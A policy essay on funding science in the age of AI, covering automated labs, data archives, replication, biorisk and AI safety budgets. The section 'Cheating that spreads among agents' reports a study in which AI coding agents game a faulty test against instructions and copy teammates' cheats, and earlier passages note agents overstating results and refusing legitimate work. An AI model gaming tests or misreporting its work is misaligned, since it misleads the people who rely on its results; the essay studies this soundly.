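Berkeley Lab hopes that a new Genesis Mission project, in which AI agents will propose and test hypotheses in A-Lab, could speed up discovery a hundredfold. To judge such a claim, a funding agency needs to know what the laboratory is counting. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. By those measures, A-Lab's 2023 run tried 355 recipes, made 36 target materials by the team's own definition, and produced no new material that its critics accept.

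### What funders are buying

The largest new US purchase of this kind is a network of programmable cloud laboratories, which scientists will operate over the internet. NSF originally offered up to $100 million, but has since awarded $380 million in public money to 20 teams over four years, an average of $4.75 million a year for each team. Its headline figure of $400 million includes upwards of $20 million from the Astera Institute, a philanthropy. The teams' subjects range from biochemistry to metals and electronics. One award of $20 million will pay for a laboratory in Utah where scientists and AI agents anywhere in the country can design, run and analyse experiments, according to the University of Utah's *U Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven 'Cloud Laboratories'* (2026).

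The Department of Energy has also bought a $47 million automated system from Ginkgo, which opened in December 2025 at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. Useful equipment can cost far less. At the Innovative Genomics Institute, a genome-editing centre in California, one engineer and one microbiologist run a $1 million automated system for studying the gut microbes of cattle.

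*Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* asks policymakers to reconsider the balance between investigator grants and funding for NSF's mid-scale instruments programme and the Department of Energy's user facilities, but it doesn't say how much money should move. The cloud laboratories, for example, cost $95 million a year, which would otherwise pay for about 380 grants the size of a typical NIH award, before university overheads. To justify that cost, the network would have to help a great many scientists who lack their own equipment.

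An agency that already owns an instrument may get more tests by paying for longer opening hours, more technicians and help for inexperienced users than by buying another machine. Google DeepMind's proposal to rent out time at existing facilities depends on this kind of spending, because a company or a small college can't use a synchrotron without people to run it.

### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

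Instruments also produce data that others can use long afterwards. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, opened in 1971 with seven structures. Contributing was voluntary until journals began to require it around the end of the 1980s. The archive adopted a common format, and its staff check every structure before releasing it. It now holds more than 230,000 structures from over 60,000 scientists. According to Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*, these structures were the training set for AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. Stephen Burley, who directs the US part of the archive, says that the Nobel laureates behind AlphaFold2 have publicly credited the archive.

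Running the archive costs far less than the experiments that fill it. Federal agencies paid $34.3 million for the US centre's core work from 2019 to 2023 and have committed $49.4 million through 2028, roughly $10 million a year. RCSB Protein Data Bank's *Impact* estimates that repeating the experiments would cost more than $20 billion. This figure assumes an average of $100,000 for each of 200,000 structures, and it measures the cost of the data, not their value. At that average, the roughly 15,000 structures that scientists added in 2024 cost about $1.5 billion, so the US centre's annual budget is less than 1% of the cost of one year's new data.

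The example makes the case for public data look stronger than it is, because we know how it turned out. Nearly 50 years passed between the first seven structures and AlphaFold2, and many other archives have led to nothing comparable. But the agencies that paid for this one didn't have to foresee AI to justify the expense. Scientists have published more than a million papers using its structures, and the structures also helped in the design of COVID-19 vaccines. An archive that is worth its cost to human researchers gives the public a chance at a later AI breakthrough for little extra money.

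Pires and colleagues give a small example of how data can help AI agents. They asked an agent for a cheap, non-toxic material not yet tried in solar cells. When the agent could use the group's database of about 15 million calculations, it rejected its first candidate because the ingredients would probably form a disordered mixture, then found a less familiar compound and planned how to make it. When it had only web search, it proposed what the literature already discusses. The researchers ran each version only once, and they built the database themselves.

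NSF's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery* (2026) offers $60 million to $100 million for 25 to 50 awards to teams that will label, combine and correct existing scientific data so that AI can use them. The programme doesn't pay for new data, which remain the responsibility of NSF's individual science directorates. Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute, worries that tight budgets will push researchers to train AI on whatever data they can find instead of first paying for better data. The history of the Protein Data Bank supports that concern, since nearly all the cost was in the experiments. Cleaning up old data is very good value if the right measurements exist, but it can't replace experiments that haven't been done.

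Autonomous laboratories could help to fill such gaps. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), Walters, McDermott and colleagues had A-Lab combine every pair of 46 common ingredients, 1,035 reactions in all. They published the failures along with the successes, which chemists rarely do, and human experts checked the software's identification of every product. Building a systematic dataset like this may be a better use of A-Lab than racing to announce new materials, because the laboratory doesn't have to discover anything and other groups can reuse all the data.

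### Objections

Robots suit only some kinds of research. They work well for experiments that consist of moving small amounts of liquid between wells on a plate. An OpenAI agent connected to Ginkgo's equipment ran more than 36,000 different reactions and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Experiments with powders are harder to automate. Walters and colleagues had to drop six ingredients that absorbed too much moisture or were unsafe to handle, and some of their products came out of the furnace as liquids or in clay-like lumps that the robots couldn't process. Fei and colleagues still seal some samples by hand, partly because full automation would be more expensive and less flexible. These limits are a good reason not to spend the whole equipment budget on robots, but they don't count against microscopes or synchrotrons, which people can operate.

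Equipment also ages, and automated equipment may age especially fast. A-Lab has run for only about three years, but its team has already built a second version and is installing a new type of furnace in the first. NSF's cloud laboratories have funding for four years, after which somebody will have to pay for repairs and staff. Modular systems like Ginkgo's, built from separate carts, let a laboratory replace one part at a time. Data last longer than machines, but they need regular funding too. Clinical Research News' *The Invisible Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a panel of specialists warned of a slow-motion crisis in the public databases that biomedical research depends on. An agency should therefore include running costs when it decides whether to build something, even if that means building less.

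When manufacturers use their own formats for data and instructions, a laboratory can't easily switch suppliers, and scientists can't run the same experiment at two sites or combine the results. NSF is trying to set common standards for its cloud laboratories, and Astera will help pay for this work. Carnegie Mellon University (2026) has won Department of Energy funding to develop tools that connect autonomous laboratories. Requiring open formats in the purchase contract would be simpler. NSF has considerable bargaining power because it is equipping 20 laboratories at once, but it will lose most of that power once the machines are in place.

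Money can't make cells grow faster or a furnace work more quickly, but it can pay for more experiments to run at once. In Fei and colleagues' laboratory, robots spend about 20 minutes weighing each sample, 20 minutes mixing it and 37 minutes preparing it for the X-ray machine, but each heating cycle takes 21 hours on average. The laboratory therefore runs two furnaces, with up to six samples in each. Recursion, a drug company in Utah, does the same on a larger scale and can run up to 2.2 million experiments on cells in a week. Scientists get more results per week this way, though they wait just as long for each one. This helps a great deal when the experiments are independent, but much less when each depends on the result of the last.

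Clinical trials are harder to speed up. A trial that measures patients' health after two years takes at least two years, even with better instruments. Better laboratory tests could prevent some failures by showing earlier which drugs are unlikely to work, and Ringeisen's institute is trying to build more precise models of disease for this purpose. But testing a promising drug still requires patients, doctors and hospitals. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* lists microscopes, synchrotrons, supercomputers and ion beams as infrastructure that governments should fund. A government that wants cures would have to fund clinical trials too.

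## The case for paying to check results

Better laboratories would let scientists test more hypotheses, but a single positive test can be wrong. Some people therefore argue that public money should move from producing findings to verification, meaning any work that establishes whether a claimed result is true. The White House at least agrees that verification needs to grow. Kratsios describes the Genesis Mission as "a science generator" and says the government must also build its counterpart, "a verifier equal in rigor and scale". Verification also matters because AI systems learn from the published literature, so an uncaught error can shape the next round of hypotheses.

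### Why cheap research is harder to trust

Producing a convincing paper used to take months of skilled work. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this effort acted as a rough filter because it discouraged people who had nothing to report. AI has removed much of that work without making papers much easier to check. A reviewer still has to find the main claims, match each one to its evidence, work out the unstated assumptions and judge the methods. A writer organises the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it from the prose.

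Ma gives two reasons to doubt that better AI would solve the problem. First, careless or dishonest authors can keep using unreliable systems as long as plausible papers bring rewards. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but someone still has to check each one separately. The second reason would be much weaker if software could check papers reliably, because many copies could run at once.

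Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, is more concerned with who is accountable for a result. When a human colleague reports something surprising, other scientists can ask how they got it, and a colleague who misleads them risks a reputation and a career. An AI agent has no reputation or career to lose, and its explanation may not match what it did. It can also try thousands of configurations overnight, far more than a scientist can review the next day. Owen and Bye had this problem with their agents' repeated training runs.

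Mo proposes recording every step automatically, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account of its work. Software would run basic checks on everything, people would inspect a random sample and anything suspicious, and experts would fully review the claims with the highest stakes. A named person would be responsible for verifying each AI contribution, which would restore some accountability if that person had enough time to check.

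Mo also estimates that the gap between scientific output and checking capacity could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. This estimate is much less convincing, because it extrapolates from the length of the tasks that agents can complete rather than the number of results they produce, and it assumes that checking capacity won't grow at all.

### A worked example

Testing more hypotheses can make findings less reliable. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time (80% power) and report an effect in 5% of the cases where none exists (a 5% false-positive rate). The scientists will confirm 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 45 of the 900 false ones, so 64% of their 125 findings will be true.

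Now suppose AI agents propose 10,000 hypotheses, of which only 2% are true. The same tests give 160 true findings and 490 false ones. Science has twice as many discoveries as before, but only 25% of the findings are true, and nobody knows which ones they are.

If scientists then replicate each of the 650 findings once, testing it again with new data at the same power and error rate, about 128 true findings and 25 false ones pass. The share of true findings among those that pass rises to 84%. However, 32 true findings fail the second test, and scientists may wrongly abandon them.

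Replication is efficient here because it concentrates on the positive results, adding 650 experiments (6.5%) to the original 10,000. Scientists could instead make the first tests stricter, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% at the same power would take about 70% more data in each of the 10,000 experiments. Even then, only 77% of the findings would be true.

The conclusion depends heavily on the quality of the hypotheses, as the results for 10,000 of them show:

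| Hypotheses that are true | True findings | False findings | Findings that are true | After one replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 97% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 98% |

Nobody has measured what share of AI hypotheses are true, and it may be higher than the share for people's hypotheses. Co-Scientist's drug choices for liver fibrosis did better than a human expert's, but that test was very small. The argument for checking every finding weakens as the share of true hypotheses rises. If 20% of AI hypotheses were true, most findings would be right without any replication. At $50,000 per replication, roughly what recent projects have paid, eliminating one false finding would cost about $70,000 if 2% of hypotheses were true and $263,000 if 20% were.

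The example also assumes that scientists report every test honestly. If an agent tries five independent analyses and reports only the best one, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 23%. In the 2% case, fewer than one finding in ten would then be true. The example also assumes that errors in the original study and the replication are independent, but a second laboratory that uses the same contaminated cells or faulty code may repeat the mistake.

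### How often published findings survive

The best recent evidence on real findings comes from SCORE, a DARPA programme on the social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate findings from 164 of these papers. Some teams reran the study, and others found existing data that the original authors hadn't used. Reviewers examined the plans in advance, and the studies were large enough that the typical one had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Only 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the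 same pattern. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The replication may have been unlucky or badly designed, or the effect may depend on some difference between the two studies that nobody thought important. The researchers also selected only positive results to replicate, and chance tends to exaggerate those, so the effects were bound to shrink somewhat. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got rates from 29% to 75%.

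SCORE also tested reproduction, which means re-running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. The researchers could get the data for only 24% of the 600 papers they assessed. They reproduced the reported result at least roughly for 74% of the 143 papers they tested, and precisely for 54%. For another 100 papers, at least five independent analysts per paper chose their own methods for the same data, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. Some published conclusions evidently depend on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently.

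The best-known figure in biomedicine is still from Amgen, a US drug company. In 2012, its scientists reported that they could confirm only six of 53 breakthrough papers, even after sometimes working alongside the original researchers. Amgen picked the papers for their commercial promise as starting points for new drugs, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary biomedical research.

In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative's 56 laboratories repeated published experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a test of gene activity, or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the researchers applied. The original effects were typically 60% larger than those in the replications.

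The study also shows how hard replication is to do well. The laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments, but an independent committee accepted only 96 of the replications, covering 47 experiments. A funder that paid for many replications without this kind of review would risk discrediting sound research because the replications were done badly.

Replications in the laboratory and in social science have cost roughly $50,000 per paper. Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen 'replication and reproducibility' will not check anything* (2026) gives about that figure for a large project in cancer biology. The Pentagon grant for the SCORE replications was $7.6 million, or about $46,000 for each of the 164 papers if all of it went to replication. Ovenden's *What a 7-Year Replication Project Says About Your Lab* (2026) puts the cost of the Brazilian project at about $240,000, or $2,500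 per valid replication. That figure is so low that it probably leaves out most of the staff time at the 56 laboratories. Repeating a large clinical trial would cost far more than any of these.

### Why so few scientists check

Scientists get jobs and grants mainly for new findings. NIH's *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) acknowledges that current measures of success rely heavily on counts of publications and citations. A scientist who confirms someone else's result therefore gains little, and one who contradicts it may offend a colleague who will review their next grant application. Most of the benefit of checking goes to other people, who avoid building on a mistake. This is the public-good problem again, which is why Kratsios calls the lack of replication a market failure. Companies do check findings before investing in them, but they don't have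 to publish what they learn.

Funders started paying for replication only recently. About ten years ago, the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer replication grants, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026). NIH later offered $50,000 per study, with an outside contractor doing the work, but applicants had to supply the methods and any unique materials straight away. The Good Science Project objected in *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* that scientists could do this only for their own studies.

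### The NIH replication programme

NIH planned a much larger effort, R3PEATS, in 2026. The first draft, in January, set aside $100 million of a $175 million budget for centres that would replicate published research. By May, NIH had cut the total to $161.7 million, with $74.4 million for four centres (*R3PEATS*, 2026).

An advisory council made up largely of NIH-funded researchers was still uneasy. FABBS's *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026) reports concerns that a few institutions would dominate replication research and that NIH would become the arbiter of which findings are strong or weak. Members also feared that a small group would choose the targets, and that the programme would reopen established science and discourage innovation.

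The version that NIH announced in September has a budget of $174 million over five years, with none of it earmarked for replicating published findings, according to Reason. It will pay for a research network, local projects to improve research methods, awards to individual scholars, and $45 million of "multi-team triangulation". Reason argues that NIH dropped the checking because the scientists whose work would have been checked objected, and that the same money could have paid for a few thousand replications.

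The magazine has a point about the council's conflict of interest, but its claim that the programme won't check anything may be overstated. Triangulation usually means several teams test the same hypothesis by different methods. This can catch errors an exact repeat would miss, such as a flaw in the original method. But the results are less conclusive, because defenders of the original finding can always blame a different answer on the new method.

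The council's worries have practical solutions. The May draft would have defined success and failure in advance for each experiment and invited researchers across the country to propose small replication projects. NIH could also choose some findings at random, so that a replication attempt would not look like an accusation.

The right amount to spend is unclear. R3PEATS will cost about $35 million a year, or 0.07% of NIH's budget. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in January 2025 that at least 20% of the budget should go to replication. That would be $9.4 billion a year, enough for 188,000 replications at $50,000 each. An agency would struggle to find that many results worth repeating, or enough laboratories to repeat them well.

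### Replication packages and prizes

Reproduction is a cheaper check because nobody has to collect new data. Kratsios wants standards for "machine-auditable" replication packages, so that researchers submit data and code in a form that lets software rerun the analysis and compare its output with the published results. In SCORE, researchers at least roughly reproduced 91% of papers when they had both the original data and the code, but 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Sharing probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because careful scientists may be more willing to share.

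A funder should also require the package to include the raw data and the cleaning code, not just the final dataset. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a test of 64 articles that a leading psychology journal published in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final dataset but only 28% from the raw data, because it was hard to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude. Even a perfect package shows only that the numbers follow from the data, so the result of a flawed experiment would still reproduce.

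Ma proposes something similar for the reasoning in a paper. Authors would publish the paper with a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that a reviewer could check one link at a time. Ma has built a prototype. Blueprints should help reviewers with honest but complicated papers, but they are less likely to stop dishonest ones, because an agent that can write a plausible paper can probably produce a plausible blueprint too.

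Kratsios also suggests prizes for people who replicate or disprove influential papers. NIH's *Replication Prize* offered a total of $850,000 for ideas about what to replicate and for examples of teams that had made replication part of their research, but not for replication results. A prize for results would have to pay the same whether or not the original finding held up, so that entrants had no reason to prefer one answer. It would also favor large laboratories, because entrants would have to pay for the experiment before they could win.

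### The gold standard order

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that set nine principles for federally funded research. The research should be reproducible, transparent, collaborative across disciplines, and free of conflicts of interest, with falsifiable hypotheses and unbiased peer review. Researchers should be open about error and uncertainty, question their own assumptions, and welcome negative results. Agencies then wrote their own plans, such as NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025).

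Few scientists would dispute the principles, but critics fear that the order may let officials dismiss inconvenient evidence, since almost any study falls short on at least one of the nine principles. For example, a study that links air pollution to early deaths may use confidential medical records that the authors can't publish. An official who dislikes the conclusion could reject the study as not transparent enough. Officials could reject many studies this way, since most of the papers SCORE assessed had no available data. An official who wanted to discredit a field could also quote the 29% success rate instead of the 75%.

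The order partly addresses this concern by directing agencies to consider the weight of the evidence and to judge each study openly on its quality and relevance, so one missing dataset shouldn't disqualify a study. But this protects inconvenient evidence only if the people weighing it are independent of the officials who want a particular answer. A funding agency doesn't need the order to pay for replications. It can pay independent teams, publish the teams' criteria in advance, and leave regulators to interpret the results alongside everyone else.

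### Which findings deserve a check

Many findings aren't worth checking because nobody will use them. A false result that everyone ignores wastes the money spent on it but does little other harm. Issues in Science and Technology also concedes that science would advance very slowly if researchers waited for certainty before publishing.

These are good arguments against replicating everything, but there is still a strong case for checking findings that are about to influence an expensive decision. Suppose NIH is considering a four-year grant of $250,000 a year that depends on one published result. A $50,000 replication costs 5% of the grant, so it pays for itself if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing a wasted project, which is a low bar in a field where half the findings fail to replicate. The case is weaker if the replication would delay urgent work, or if the project could succeed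 without the finding.

An agency could also use forecasts to choose which findings to replicate. In SCORE, two groups of people predicted which findings would replicate, and they were right 76% and 78% of the time. The automated methods in the same programme were not consistently effective. Replication is probably most useful for findings that matter a great deal and that forecasters disagree about.

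Another objection is that science already tests its findings by using them. If a result is wrong, experiments that build on it will fail, and researchers will eventually drop it. This works well when failure is quick and obvious, as when an engineer's device doesn't work, but less well in biology, where an experiment can fail for many reasons and scientists rarely publish the failures. One laboratory after another can then waste money on the same false lead. Kratsios cites an estimate that irreproducible preclinical biomedical research misdirects $28 billion a year. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, it would be 80 times the annual cost of R3PEATS.

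Sometimes scientists discover an error and the field carries on regardless. Kratsios describes a celebrated 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease. By 2012 other researchers had shown that its results were irreproducible, and the drug company behind the work had ended its development programme. The paper still went on to collect more than 800 citations, and the journal didn't retract it until 15 years after publication. More money for replication would not have solved this, because the replications already existed. Scientists also need to see failed replications when they look up the original paper. NIH took a small step towards this in September 2026 with Linked Discoveries, an experimental tool that links articles in PubMed, its database of biomedical papers, to closely related publications.

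## The case for paying for safety and for independent tests of AI systems

A finding that passes every check can still do harm. Research on how a virus infects cells, for example, may help one laboratory design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Specialists call this dual-use research. If AI speeds up discovery in general, some dangerous discoveries will also come sooner, so some researchers want funders to favour technologies that protect people from them.

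A separate argument is that the public should pay for independent tests of the AI systems scientists now rely on, because the few companies that build them have little reason to publish tests that make their products look bad. A funder could accept this argument without worrying about engineered viruses.

### Choosing which technology comes first

Sandbrink and colleagues argue in *Differential technology development* that governments should consider how technologies affect one another, not just each one separately. Some technologies reduce the risk from others, and some can replace a more dangerous one. Governments already act on this idea when they promote low-emission energy over its alternatives. Timing matters most. A method for making vaccines quickly, for example, is worth far more if it arrives before an engineered virus appears than five years afterwards.

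The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends screening all but the shortest orders for synthetic genetic material, so that suppliers know who is buying what. It also recommends using AI to detect outbreaks early.

To apply the principle, a funder has to predict which research will prove dangerous and be able to influence its timing. Both are hard in basic science, where nobody knows what a project will find. But the value of some protective technologies hardly depends on such predictions. For example, a system that detects outbreaks early helps against both natural and engineered viruses.

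### A year of science against a year of danger

Danger could also be a reason to slow down all of science. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to work out whether it is by imagining that the world pauses all science for one year. The pause would leave people slightly poorer and less healthy later on. But it would also delay by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups can engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones. From then on, everyone faces an extra annual risk of death, *d*, and the pause spares them one year of it.

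Clancy first explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. The time of perils begins when the child is born. If the child dies, the grandchild will never exist, so the family loses 2*d* lifetimes from an extra year of danger. The benefits of science arrive so late that only the grandchild enjoys them. If a year of science improves the grandchild's life by a proportion *x* through higher income and *y* through better health, it is worthwhile when 2*d* is less than *x* + *y*.

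Clancy estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by about 0.25%. On his welfare scale, a healthy year is worth 2 and a 0.25% rise in income is worth 0.0025, so *x* is 0.125%. Life expectancy worldwide was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, so *y* is about 0.26%. Science therefore breaks even when *d* is about 0.19%.

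The full model covers the whole world population and adds more realistic delays. A discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas a virus can cross the world in weeks. Clancy also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends no longer predict the future, so he gives less weight to distant benefits. With these changes, and a more careful treatment of health, the break-even risk falls to about 0.13%.

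For the actual risk, Clancy used a 2022 forecasting tournament. It brought together specialists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. He converted their forecasts of engineered pandemics into annual risks of death:

| | No new danger | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra annual risk of death | 0 | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | 0.1315% |
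| Expected deaths a year among 8 billion people | 0 | 170,000 | 3.1 million | 10.5 million |
| Benefit of a dollar spent on science | 69 | 68 | 48 | 0 |

The last row compares the dollar with one given to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Even under the experts' forecast, science loses less than a third of its value. To cancel all of that value, engineered viruses would have to kill about as many people every year as COVID-19 did in 2021.

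The result changes when Clancy includes human extinction, which would also destroy everything that future generations might have enjoyed. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 4,400. At that risk, a pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present welfare, and many people would think it obviously is. At the superforecasters' figure of about 1 in 625,000, the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years of present welfare for a pause to be better. Whether faster science is good therefore depends mainly on a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

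### Whose forecasts to trust

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. In the tournament, the people who best predicted what others would say gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, than the least worried did, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. Specialists' estimates in an older exercise also seem to have been too high. Their central estimates implied almost three biological attacks by particular groups between 2013 and 2022, and there was apparently one.

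A more recent test also favoured the superforecasters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and Kleinman, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and others only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked people to predict the results, and they report the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. In the AI group, 5.2% of novices completed all three core tasks. The typical superforecaster had predicted 16% and the typical virologist 40%. However, the groups were small enough for chance to explain the difference, and being right about a trial due within months doesn't show that someone can estimate the risk of extinction.

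Critics doubt that anyone can estimate extinction risk reliably. A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that presented the tournament's results, pointed out that the general public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. Nobody knows whether forecasters and experts are equally sensitive to the wording. If they are, neither of Clancy's extinction figures is very reliable.

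The model also leaves out the dangers of AI itself. Clancy's reason is that companies outside the academic system drive progress in AI, so public science funding has little effect on it. But according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both groups in the tournament thought biology less likely to cause a catastrophe than either AI or nuclear weapons. The omission matters more now that governments pay for AI agents to run laboratories.

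Newer estimates of biological risk support spending on protection but not a general slowdown. In a survey of 46 specialists, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers attacks by lone individuals and estimates that AI might add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss equivalent to about $100 billion. This death toll is about a thousandth of the one that would justify a pause in Clancy's model. But a programme that cut the risk by 1% would still be worth $1 billion a year.

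Clancy similarly recommends that funders treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals and pay for each, except in fields where the danger is unusually obvious, such as experiments that make viruses more harmful. His model also shows why protection needs its own funding. In the model, the time of perils lasts 50 years on average, so bringing it forward by a year does no net harm to humanity's chances of survival if the annual extinction risk also falls permanently by about 2%. Clancy guesses that a year of ordinary science would reduce that risk by only about 0.26%; a programme aimed at the danger could plausibly do better.

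The tournament's forecasts are another reason to choose protection that works against any virus. Superforecasters put the chance that an engineered virus kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 at 4%, and the chance that some other pathogen does so at 3.6%. Early detection or faster vaccines would address both, so paying for them would be reasonable even for a funder who thinks the fear of bioweapons is exaggerated.

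### Cheating that spreads among agents

The case for independent tests has better evidence, because researchers can observe how AI agents behave. Owen and Bye found that agents sometimes overstate their results. Agents also increasingly work in teams, where one builds on another's output.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for its code, including a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code solely to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

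Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams with a shared file, which listed each teammate's previous code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round the file was empty, but 33% cheated. A further experiment traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the file showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated as well, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

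Catching the cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the file also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats were labelled "rejected". Vaid offers two explanations for the copying: agents may treat acceptance as permission, and the file also shows them a method that works. The second would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. If it is right, a laboratory that catches an agent faking an analysis should also remove the analysis from the records that other agents read.

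Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In teams with one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second warning cut it to two. But warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat.

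Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a real research project. But the same model rarely cheated alone and almost always cheated when others did, which shows that testing one agent at a time can miss a serious fault. The results also show the value of an independent tester, who can test competing companies' models under the same conditions and publish the ranking regardless of which company comes last.

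### Tests of misuse in biology

Independent tests can also show that a danger is smaller than people feared. In the trial with 153 novices, AI made no significant difference to how many finished the core tasks. Hong and Kleinman pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their success rate.

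AI helped novices far more with tasks they could do at a computer than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A funder that paid only for computer-based tests, which are cheaper, could misjudge what people can do in a laboratory.

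Tests of research agents have to measure both how often an agent misses hazards and how often it refuses legitimate work. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a test with 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. An agent that refused every task would be safe but useless to a biologist, while a company competing for customers may be tempted to make its agent refuse too little.

Even an independent tester may need a company's help. Some of the models in the novices' trial had their biosecurity safeguards switched off, which presumably required their developers to cooperate. Public money can pay for the laboratory and the staff, but it can't guarantee access to models without safeguards.

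### What governments spend

Britain has one of the best-known public programmes. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, with an initial £100 million, to test advanced models. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project launched with £15 million, according to Transformer. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than $36.3 million, according to GovConExec, and had made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

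Some of that money is private. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) puts OpenAI's share at about £5.6 million of the £27 million total, and lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as other backers. Canada's share pays for four projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Early reports said there would be a second round of grants in the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely this year. It is hard for researchers to build a career or a laboratory when their funding may not return.

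Britain's ARIA committed £59 million in 2024 to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to provide mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. ARIA spends around £10 million a year on AI-driven discovery, making it one of the few places where safety has a comparable budget.

American programmes have been smaller. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the federal government. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. In 2023 the NSF and Open Philanthropy offered $20 million for research on the safety of machine-learning systems. The White House's $5 billion pledge for AI in science is more than 100 times either amount. Even the Alignment Project's international fund is about a tenth of the $380 million the NSF has awarded for cloud laboratories.

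Testing an AI agent costs much less than building the robotic laboratory it controls, so these ratios don't prove that safety is underfunded. It is better to compare the budgets with the likely losses. If GovAI's estimate of $100 billion a year is even roughly right, all of these budgets are tiny by comparison.

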